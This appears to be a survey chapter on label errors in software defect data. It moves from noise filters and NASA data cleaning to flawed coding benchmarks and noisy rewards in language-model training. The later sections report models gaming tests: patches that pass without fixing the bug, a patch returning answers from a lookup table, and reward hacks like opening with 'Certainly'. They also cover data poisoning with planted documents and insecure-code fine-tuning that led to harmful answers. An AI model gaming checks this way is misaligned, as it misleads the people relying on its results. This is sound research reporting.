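Flagging labels that disagree with a model's predictions takes only computing time, but the model may be the one that is wrong. Suppose 100 files have the same measurements, and 30 of them are truly defective. The best prediction for all of them is "clean", so the filter flags the 30 defective files even though every label is correct. If the researcher deletes them, the group's defect rate falls from 30% to zero. A model trained on the remaining files can no longer distinguish this group from one that is almost never defective, though it will score very well on test data that went through the same filter.

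Kim and colleagues developed *Closest List Noise Identification*, a variant that looks at similar files instead of training a model. For each file, the algorithm finds the five others with the most similar measurements, leaving out files it has already flagged. If at least three of the five have the opposite label, it flags the file. It repeats this process until the files flagged in two successive rounds overlap by at least 99%.

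These settings worked best in their experiments, but they can cause the algorithm to flag small groups of correctly labelled files. The algorithm flags a file unless at least three of its five neighbours have the same label. If a project has only three defective files of an unusual kind, each has at most two neighbours of that kind, so the algorithm flags all three when the other files nearby are clean. Kim and colleagues criticised an earlier method for treating outliers as noise, since mislabelled files are often not outliers. Their own method avoids that mistake but can still remove rare files that are correctly labelled.

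They tested the algorithm on SWT and Debug, the two parts of Eclipse from their experiments with flipped labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, it found 83% of the wrong labels in SWT and 87% in Debug. Its precision was 62% and 68%. In SWT, which has 1,485 files, that means about 395 flags, of which about 148 were on labels that nobody had flipped. Kim and colleagues then reversed every flagged label in SWT and trained their four types of model again:

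| Type of model | F1 with 15% of labels wrong, before and after correction | With 30% wrong | With 45% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Bayesian network | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.59 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.24 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.42 |

The correction helped the support vector machine most at 15% and 30% noise, which had hurt it badly. At those levels, the correction made almost no difference to the models that noise had affected little. At 45%, it made the support vector machine worse, because nearly half of each file's neighbours have wrong labels and are little use for checking its label.

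### Confident learning

A simple filter uses one cut-off for all classes, which is a problem when defects are rare. A model may seldom give any file more than a 50% chance of being defective, so the filter would almost never flag a "clean" label as wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) addressed this in *Confident Learning* by giving each class its own cut-off, and released their method as a free program called cleanlab.

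Suppose a project has 900 files labelled clean and 100 labelled defective. As in classification filtering, cross-validation gives each file a probability from a model that was not trained on that file. The method then takes four steps.

The threshold for each label is the average probability of that label among the files that have it, say 0.40 for "defective" and 0.92 for "clean".

**The method counts the confident cases.** A file counts as probably defective if its probability of being defective is at least 40%, and as probably clean if its probability of being clean is at least 92%. For example, a file labelled clean with a 45% chance of being defective counts as probably defective, although a simple filter would not flag it. A file with a 20% chance of being defective reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out. If a file reached more than one threshold, the method would choose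 the class with the higher probability.

| Label | Probably clean | Probably defective | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 680 | 40 | 180 | 900 |
| Defective | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

**Scale up the counts.** The method assumes that the uncounted files split in the same proportions as the others with the same label. It multiplies the first row by 900/720 and the second by 100/50:

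| Label | Estimated truly clean | Estimated truly defective |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 850 | 50 |
| Defective | 20 | 80 |

The estimated error rate is (50 + 20) / 1,000, or 7%. The table also gives the two rates used in the cut-off formula for noisy labels. Of the 130 files estimated to be defective, 50 (38%) are labelled clean, and of the 870 estimated to be clean, 20 (2%) are labelled defective. A model trained on these labels with a 50% cut-off would flag only files whose true chance of being defective is at least 81%.

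By default, the method deletes as likely errors the 50 files in the first table that were confidently counted in a class other than their label. A researcher can instead delete the estimated number of errors, 50 from the "clean" files and 20 from the "defective" ones, choosing the files whose labels have the lowest probability. When the final model is trained, each remaining defective file gets a weight of 130/80, or about 1.6, to make up for the missing ones.

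Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find all the wrong labels and no others, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. The proof assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that all files of the same true class have the same ideal probability, which means that the features fully determine the class. Defect data meet neither condition, so the method may count some of the ordinary uncertainty about defects as label errors.

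The evidence from image data is mixed. Northcutt and colleagues randomly switched labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, at rates that depended on the class, matching the assumption in the proof. Their method, confident learning, beat seven others for learning with noisy labels. It also found real errors in ImageNet, a much larger collection, where they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". But in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the errors that confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

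Agreement between strong models may work better than confident learning for finding label errors. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used two of the best image models together to check ImageNet's labels. For any given number of flags, this method was more precise. Its precision fell as it flagged more pictures, so it is most useful for deciding which labels a person should check first.

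### Relabelling commits with language models

The methods described so far learn from the faulty data what a correct label looks like. A language model trained on other text can judge an example without using the project's labels. König and colleagues tested this on identifying which commits fix bugs, the first step in building defect data.

The researchers gave seven models the message and changed code of each commit, limited to ten files and fifty lines per file, and asked whether the commit's main purpose was to repair a defect. All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company can label private code without sending it to anyone. It can also repeat the process years later with the same model, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear. For comparison, the researchers also searched the messages for words such as "fix" and "bug".

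The main test used 34 Java projects in which people had checked the bug report types. The table compares these results with those on BugsInPy, one of the three collections that contain only confirmed fixes.

| Method | Parameters | F1 on BugsInPy (fixes only) | Precision on Java projects | Recall on Java projects | F1 on Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small3.2 | 24 billion | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
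| qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| gemma4 | 12 billion | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| codestral | 22 billion | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| codegemma | 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Keyword search | – | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The five language models in the table rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests. False alarms are impossible in a collection that contains only fixes, so a model can score well there by flagging everything, as codegemma nearly did. In a more ordinary project, where 20% of the commits were fixes, flagging everything would give a precision of 20% and an F1 of 0.33.

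On the Java projects, the best models clearly beat the keyword search, and the largest model was not the best. A second, longer prompt instructed the models to trust the changed code over the wording of the message and gave six examples, four of which were not fixes. This prompt raised precision but lowered recall, and with it the five leading models no longer differed significantly.

Precision also varied between projects, from 0.34 to 0.83 for mistral-small3.2. The true values may be higher, because the reference labels treat a fix as a non-fix if nobody linked it to a bug report. König and colleagues used this model and the longer prompt to label 389,567 commits from 33 projects, and it marked 79,696 as fixes. If its precision there matches the 59% it had on the checked projects, up to about 33,000 of those labels are wrong. They therefore call the result a "silver standard" instead of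 the truth. They did not test the strongest hosted models.

### How much error a conclusion can survive

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether errors could change the conclusion. A sensitivity analysis tests this without finding the errors, by varying the assumed amount of error.

Suppose the records show 120 defective files per 1,000 by newcomers and 100 per 1,000 by veterans. The true ratio between the groups is the recorded ratio divided by the ratio of the recording rates. If developers record 60% of newcomers' defective files and 50% of veterans', both ratios are 1.2, so the groups are equally prone to defects. Newcomers' files are therefore more prone to defects only if their recording rate is less than 1.2 times that of veterans' files. This is a demanding condition, since the linking rates that Bird's team found for minor and severe bugs in the Apache web server differed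 by a factor of about four. If the records showed 300 defective files per 1,000 by newcomers, the recording rates would have to differ by more than a factor of three to reverse the result.

To test a finding about a trained model, a researcher can estimate the error rates from a small audit, flip labels at those rates, and retrain the model many times to see how often the finding holds. Kim's experiments with injected errors are an example. But such tests start with data that already contain errors, and they cover only the kinds of error the researcher thinks to simulate.

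### What happened to the NASA data

In the early 2000s, NASA's Metrics Data Program published measurements of NASA software modules and a record of which modules had defects. More than a quarter of 208 defect-prediction studies from 2000 to 2010 used these data sets. The source code was not public, so researchers could not check the data against it.

Gray, Bowes and colleagues cleaned all 13 original data sets in *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets* and found that each lost between 6% and 90% of its recorded values. The faults they list include repeated modules, modules with the same measurements but opposite labels, missing values, columns that never vary, duplicate columns, and a module with 1.1 lines of code.

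Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, then found that two versions of the data were in circulation, one from NASA's site and one from a public archive called Promise. The two versions differed for every data set. CM1, for example, had 505 modules and 43 columns in one version and 498 modules and 22 columns in the other. Of five studies they examined in the field's leading journal, three had used NASA's version, one had used the Promise version, and the fifth had used an unknown version. None of the five, one of which Shepperd had helped to write, had removed duplicates.

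Shepperd and colleagues searched for faulty rows by looking for impossible values, such as negative counts, and by writing 18 rules for how values in different columns must relate. For example, a module cannot have more lines of comments than total lines. Another rule compares the number of paths through a module with its number of operators, and they cite a module with a path count of 128 and no executable lines. In the MC1 dataset, 4,841 of 9,466 modules had an implausible value.

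They removed the faults in a fixed order because the order affects the result. Suppose three modules have the same measurements and are labeled clean, defective and clean. If a program deletes the duplicate first, two modules with opposite labels remain, and the next step deletes both. If it deletes a contradictory pair first, the third module stays in the data as "clean", with no sign that its label was in doubt.

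Shepperd and colleagues published two cleaned versions of the NASA defect data sets. One leaves out only rows with errors or missing values, and the other also leaves out duplicate and contradictory rows. They disagreed with the view of Gray's team that duplicates are always a problem. When the site hosting the cleaned data closed, Shepperd moved the data to another archive under the title *NASA MDP Software Defects Data Sets* (2018).

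In *The Jinx on the NASA Software Defect Data Sets* (2016), Petrić, Bowes and colleagues found further faults in the cleaned versions. They worked from copies in the Promise archive, which may not match the originals. The cleaned PC4, for example, has 1,287 modules in their copy and 1,270 in another team's.

They added two rules. First, the number of lines in a module should equal the sum of its code lines, comment lines, mixed lines and blank lines. They allowed a difference of one, because a tool may or may not count a closing bracket. Second, the recorded total should equal the code lines plus the mixed lines. The second rule held in every set except JM1, one of the eleven, where almost every row broke it. The table shows some of the results for the version without duplicates.

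| Data set | Original modules | Modules after Shepperd's cleaning | Share of those that break a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MW1 | 403 | 253 | 0% |
| PC1 | 1,107 | 705 | 6% |
| KC3 | 458 | 194 | 37% |
| PC4 | 1,458 | 1,287 | 82% |
| MC1 | 9,466 | 1,988 | 94% |
| PC5 | 17,186 | 1,711 | 95% |
| MC2 | 161 | 125 | 99% |
| JM1 | 10,878 | about 7,780 | over 99% |

Deleting these rows leaves MC1 and PC4 with no defective modules, so neither can train a defect predictor. Deletion may also be the wrong response, because a broken sum shows that one of several counts is wrong or that the tool defined them differently, but does not show that the label is wrong. If only the count of blank lines is faulty, a researcher could drop that column and keep every row.

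#### Did the rankings change?

A 2008 comparison of 22 types of model on the NASA data found no significant difference among the best 17. The result influenced later work because it implied that the choice of model hardly mattered. In *Revisiting the Impact of Classification Techniques on the Performance of Defect Prediction*, Ghotra, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) repeated the comparison with 31 techniques, measuring AUC in ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. They used a statistical test that sorts techniques into groups with clearly different results.

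On the original NASA data, 24 of the 31 techniques were in the top group and seven in the lower one. On the cleaned data, the techniques formed four groups of 10, 12, 4 and 5. Combinations of models built on logistic regression were at the top, and support vector machines were at the bottom.

Cleaning the data separated the techniques more than it reordered them. All seven techniques in the lower group on the original data were in the bottom two groups on the cleaned data, along with two from the original top group. This would be expected if errors shrink the differences between models. But cleaning also removed duplicates and the entire KC4 data set, so the change has several possible causes.

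Ghotra and colleagues also found four groups in ten open-source data sets that had not gone through this cleaning, so the old conclusion that the choice of model hardly matters looks doubtful for reasons beyond the cleaning. However, the new ranking is still based partly on faulty data, because their clean NASA collection includes JM1 and PC4, which later failed Petrić's rules.

### Removing, correcting or leaving alone

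The benefit of cleaning depends on how many errors there are and how precise the cleaner is. If a share r of the labels is wrong at random, 10,000 examples are about as useful as 10,000 × (1 − 2r)² correct ones. On SWT, Kim's algorithm found 83% of the wrong labels but also flagged 12.5% of the correct ones.

| Treatment of 10,000 examples | Equivalent number of correct examples if 20% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
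|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 3,600 | 8,100 |
| Delete the flagged examples | about 6,040 | about 8,060 |
| Reverse the flagged labels | about 5,360 | about 5,560 |

At 20% noise, either deleting the flagged files or reversing their labels helps. At 5%, deletion doesn't help, and reversal raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to almost 13% because most of the flags are false alarms. The real false-alarm rate would probably be somewhat lower at 5%, since fewer of each file's neighbours would have wrong labels. On the other hand, the calculation treats the deleted files as a random sample, when they are likely to be the unusual ones.

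Liebchen, Twala and colleagues (2007), in *Filtering, robust filtering, polishing*, used a large set of real project data to compare doing nothing with two kinds of filtering and with filtering followed by "polishing", which corrects suspicious values instead of deleting them. The true values were unknown, so they judged the results by the number of implausible values and by how well a decision tree fitted the cleaned data. All three methods beat doing nothing. Polishing did best, because it removed the least data and gave the lowest error rate, but it also created new implausible values.

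If decision trees were used to clean the data, a decision tree's fit to the cleaned data is a questionable measure of whether the cleaning worked. When one tree identifies the values that look wrong and those values are moved closer to its predictions, another tree will naturally fit the data better, whether or not the corrections are right.

Liebchen (2010), in *Data cleaning techniques for software engineering data sets*, tested the methods again on simulated data with known errors. None did well, though a filter that kept training and test data apart did best. Polishing and a filter that trained and tested its tree on the same data did very poorly. Liebchen concluded that cleaning needs people who understand the data and a process that others can repeat.

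Many studies can measure only whether cleaning improves the final model. *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024) tried confident learning and other filters on automatically labelled vulnerabilities, but without the true labels it could not show whether the deleted examples had been mislabelled.

#### Testing a cleaner with known errors

Researchers test a cleaning technique directly by changing some of the labels in data they believe to be nearly correct and checking how many of those changes it finds. Liebchen and Shepperd recommend such tests and mention one by Yoon and Bae, who compared six techniques on 48 artificial data sets and three real ones. They also warn that different ways of judging a technique can lead to contradictory conclusions.

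These tests can mislead because the starting data may already contain errors. About 8% of SWT's recorded bugs had no link to a fix, so some of the 148 apparent false alarms in Kim's test may have been real errors. The tests can also mislead because researchers usually add errors at random. Such errors are easy to find, since a randomly changed label tends to disagree with its neighbours.

When label errors follow a pattern, a cleaning method can keep the wrong labels and flag the correct ones. Suppose a security data set contains 100 functions that developers only renamed, and a faulty script has marked 90 of them as vulnerable. A model trained on these data learns to label renamed functions as vulnerable, so it accepts the 90 wrong labels and flags the 10 correct ones. Deleting the flagged functions makes the data look more consistent, but it removes the only examples that could have corrected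 the final model. A small manual audit would reveal the problem, which a test with random errors would miss.

### Fewer good examples or more poor ones?

Cleaning usually leaves less data, and losing examples can do more harm than removing errors does good. By the formula above, 10,000 examples with 20% random errors are worth about as much as 3,600 correct ones. A team should therefore use a hand-checked subset if it can check 5,000 examples, but keep the full set if it can check only 2,000. This agrees with Rahman's finding that size mattered more than bias, provided the errors are not too frequent. The formula does not apply to systematic errors.

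Recent work on vulnerability detection favours higher-quality data, though by small margins. *CleanVul* (2024) used a language model to identify which changes in security commits actually repair a flaw. Models trained on the result were right 64.9% of the time on SVEN, a separate test set, compared with 55.8% for models trained on PrimeVul. On PrimeVul's own test set, the difference was less than a point (58.1% against 57.2%). The two datasets also come from different sources, so cleaner labels may not explain the whole difference.

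Yadav and Wilson find it difficult to build a vulnerability dataset that is both large enough and sound enough, and note that automated attempts have repeatedly had quality problems. One possible compromise is their approach of training first on ordinary bug fixes, which are easy to collect, so that the scarce security repairs do not have to teach a model everything about repairing code.

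## What do flawed data do to large language models and coding agents?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. A coding agent is such a model with tools that let it open files, edit them and run commands before it submits a solution. Both learn from far more data than a defect predictor does, usually in three stages, and noise means something different at each stage.

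The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web text and code. As Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) note in *Quality In, Quality Out*, the openly available model DeepSeek-Coder was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. No one labels this material, because each token serves as the label for the text before it, so careless programs count as much as careful ones. Noise here means text that nobody would want the model to reproduce, such as insecure code or false statements.

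In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a smaller set of chosen examples, often requests paired with good answers. Noise in these pairs means a bad answer where there should be a good one.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes behaviour like the best-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests, with a reward of 1 if the code passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The reward takes the place of the label, so noise here means a 1 for wrong code or a 0 for correct code.

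### Training on low-quality code

Companies rarely publish the training data for their code generators, so most studies can only count flaws in the models' output. Improta and colleagues controlled the training data. They collected 5.5 million Python functions with descriptions from a public archive and set aside 551,641 of them for testing. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, with 686 rules, 582 of them about security. It flagged 4.98% of the 4.4 million training functions, and another 0.84% were not valid Python.

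The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small DeepSeek-Coder model on all the training functions and another copy on the 4.16 million that Semgrep had not flagged. Each copy then wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions, and Semgrep checked the results.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated functions with a quality issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
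| Generated functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Problems solved in HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises with tests | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the examples cut the share of low-quality functions by more than half, and the model solved as many exercises as before. The filter hardly changed the number of syntax errors, which suggests that the model doesn't copy most of them from its training data.

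The improvement was smallest for the most serious problems. Based on the published shares, departures from recommended practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding, fell by about 75%, security issues by about 45%, and correctness issues by about 32%.

Semgrep both filtered the training data and judged the output, so the experiment shows that a model writes fewer of the patterns Semgrep recognises if it sees fewer of them. Flaws that Semgrep misses stayed in the training set, and nobody measured them in the output. Both versions also had the same pre-training, which was not filtered and may explain some of the remaining 2.16%. The model has only 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version once.

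### How SWE-bench turns bug fixes into tasks

SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, uses the same kinds of records as defect data. It pairs resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub with the code changes that resolved them. The agent receives the report and the project as it was before the change, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are included to catch an agent that breaks something else. A submitted change, or patch, counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

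The developers' own fix passes the tests by design, but the tests can still reject a correct patch (a *false rejection*) or accept a wrong one (a *false pass*).

OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of these, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

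- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. One task asks the program pylint to read type hints, and the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A fix that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three reports, but the task describes only the third.
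- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that o3 often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound.

False passes are harder to notice because a passing result gives people little reason to investigate. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch alongside the developers' fix to compare their behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tests accepted such a patch for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. These figures show what the tests would accept, but an agent trying to fix the bug may seldom submit such a patch.

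### Leaked and memorised answers

Some tasks include their own solutions. *SWE-Bench+* (2024), as cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was already in the issue report or its comments.

Models may also have seen the answers in pre-training, since the projects are public and the fixes are years old. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 gave the exact change to Django, a web framework, after seeing a sentence fragment. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. A date-based split cannot easily prevent this data leakage, because the test tasks are older than the models.

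Memorization and over-strict tests make each other's effects worse. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task and mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter was added around version 4.1. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model without that kind of knowledge fails such tasks, so a higher score can partly reflect how much of the benchmark a model has already seen.

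OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks and written requirements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, retracts that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated review had flagged 200 tasks, while engineers, five to a task, identified 249. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels that benchmark "Flawed". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

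### What it took to repair a benchmark

The makers of SWE-Bench Pro then reviewed all 731 public tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Automated audits, including one that looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected, flagged 200 tasks in the last round, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. When an engineer changed a task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix wrote a solution from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

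| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading program or its environment could decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests demanded something that the description never stated | 119 | 22 |
| The tests missed part of the change or checked irrelevant details | 1 | 33 |
| The description gave away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The description contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
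| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the total, twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from the first row, which is mostly adjustments to the files that run the tests. Without that row, 233 tasks remain, or 32%.

Dan and colleagues also closed several ways to pass without solving the task. During the repairs, one leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and only 237 of those tasks still passed once the researchers blocked access. In the revised version, the agent can connect only to the model, and a fresh copy of the environment grades its patch. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so many failures on the old version came from flaws in the benchmark.

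Even after the repair, the remaining successes may not reflect a model's ability to solve the tasks. Dan and colleagues point out that blocking the network stops a model from looking up a fix but not from remembering one. The engineers also wrote no new tests, so weak ones could remain. Rajan sampled 100 of the revised tasks and found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch produced in a single round of attacks.

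Newer benchmarks try to avoid mined tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, and 76 of the tasks stay private so that models cannot learn them. Nearly half of the tasks also come with sample patches, including correct alternatives and lazy or deceptive attempts, which the grader must classify correctly before release. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 67.3%, though Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them hard.

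### When the same tests give the rewards

A faulty benchmark misleads people who read its scores. If a developer trains a model on similar tasks, the faults also affect the model. Several public collections of training tasks, including SWE-Gym, are built like SWE-bench. Each task has an issue report, the code from before the fix, and hidden tests that determine the reward during training.

Most of the recent studies use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades the attempts at each task against each other:

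advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

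Now suppose four of the eight attempts are correct, but the tests call a function by a name the task does not mention, and only one of the four happens to use it. That attempt gets +2.65. The other three correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the four wrong ones, so the model learns to guess the name.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this can happen in SWE-Gym. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged every check in the tests that decide whether a problem is fixed. For each suspicious check, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed in the doubtful detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were faulty by this standard. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the flagged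 checks without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the description nor the project's code settled what the check required.

The faults were more common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the starting model failed in all eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the description raised successes from zero to seven out of eight.

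To see what this does to training, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on three sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set:

| Training set | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | Baseline |
| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | No better than the baseline, averaged over two benchmarks |
| Audited tasks of matching difficulty | 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, 2.7 higher on SWE-bench Pro |

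The second row shows the result of a common shortcut, dropping tasks that a model never solves. It doesn't help because those tasks mostly give eight zeros, so the model learns nothing from them. The faulty tasks that do harm are those the model sometimes solves, which the shortcut keeps. They supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned.

The gains are modest and come from one model of moderate size. The SWE-bench Verified scores also rely on tests that OpenAI found partly faulty, but the gain was similar on the other benchmark, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

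False passes were common too. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests on audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong by a conservative rule. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong patches did not measurably change the trained model's scores on new tasks.

Fine-tuning data can contain the same error. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an openly available coding model, was fine-tuned on records of agents at work whose patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of those patches with the intended fixes. In 19.4%, the patch and the fix behaved differently on a case that the report describes, but many of the differences were harmless, such as the order of the output. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. In a second public collection, the share was 5.4%. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests use and returned answers from a table. No person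 checked the model's judgements, and reviews by other models put the share in the first collection between 6.4% and 10.5%. Rajan did not test whether these examples made the trained models worse.

### Which reward errors average out?

Random errors in rewards behave much like random errors in labels. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes them with two rates, the share of wrong attempts that get a reward and the share of correct attempts that do not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show that the average difference in reward between correct and wrong attempts then shrinks by this factor:

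1 − false-pass rate − false-rejection rate

As with defect labels, the model learns more slowly as this factor shrinks, learns nothing when it is zero, and learns the wrong thing when it is negative. In experiments on code, false passes harmed training somewhat more than false rejections when the factor was the same.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately flipped rewards while training a model on short Python exercises. When a flip reversed the results of all attempts at an exercise together, performance stayed within about one point of clean training at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. Flipping individual test results independently did more harm, lowering performance by about three points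 at an error rate of only 10%. In both cases the researchers drew new errors each time an exercise came up in training, so no particular mistake was rewarded consistently.

When a real test is wrong, it usually makes the same mistake every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal sums using an answer checker with consistent errors built in. Consistently rejecting correct answers in one format only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistent false passes were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and went on to reason mostly correctly, but stopped improving at about 64% correct, according to Gupta and Joshi, against 86% with a sound checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation program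 output with invented numbers, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The rate of false passes at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no damage from consistent errors that occur naturally. The study trained two copies of a model on the same 250 Python exercises, one rewarded by the original tests (about three per exercise) and the other by a larger set (about 105 per exercise). The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new exercises, however, the copy trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points better, and a difference above 0.75 points was unlikely. On inspection, 48% of the false passes were truly wrong programs, while many of the others came from faults in the larger set of tests. The rate of false passes did not grow during training, and the wrong programs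 were varied, with no trick the model could reuse. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so a larger model might behave differently.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile such results by asking whether the model can find the error and reproduce it at will. A model can easily repeat a word that triggers a reward, but it can't easily exploit a hundred unrelated gaps in a hundred tests. This fits the SWE-Gym result, where catching some of the false passes made no measurable difference. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

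### Planted documents

Pre-training is also vulnerable to documents that somebody plants on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million and with 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Unlike the effect of random errors, the effect of the planted documents did not depend on their share of the training data.

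A probable reason is that clean text can counteract a wrong document only if it covers the same subject. Adding millions of ordinary pages does not correct a pattern that appears in none of them.

The largest of these models is small by current standards, and later work suggests that the number is not fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted text had roughly the same effect on the stated preferences of models of every size after pre-training. After the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, larger models kept less of this effect, under 15% at 1.3 billion parameters compared with about 40% at 65 million. These studies planted different kinds of text, so their results do not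 directly contradict each other, but they show that a result measured after pre-training may not hold for the finished model.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-workers found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could change how it behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on examples in which the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. Some of the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions.

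The flawed code alone does not explain this effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user, although the controls do not prove this. The effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

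Betley's experiment does not mean that ordinary bad code in a training set makes a model malicious, because its examples were chosen for their flaws. In the data that Improta and colleagues used, security flaws affected about 1% of the functions, and most were human mistakes. This distinction may also matter for faulty rewards, since the wrong programs that passed the weak Python tests look like honest attempts, while a patch that looks up the expected answers in a table does not.

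### What carries over from defect data

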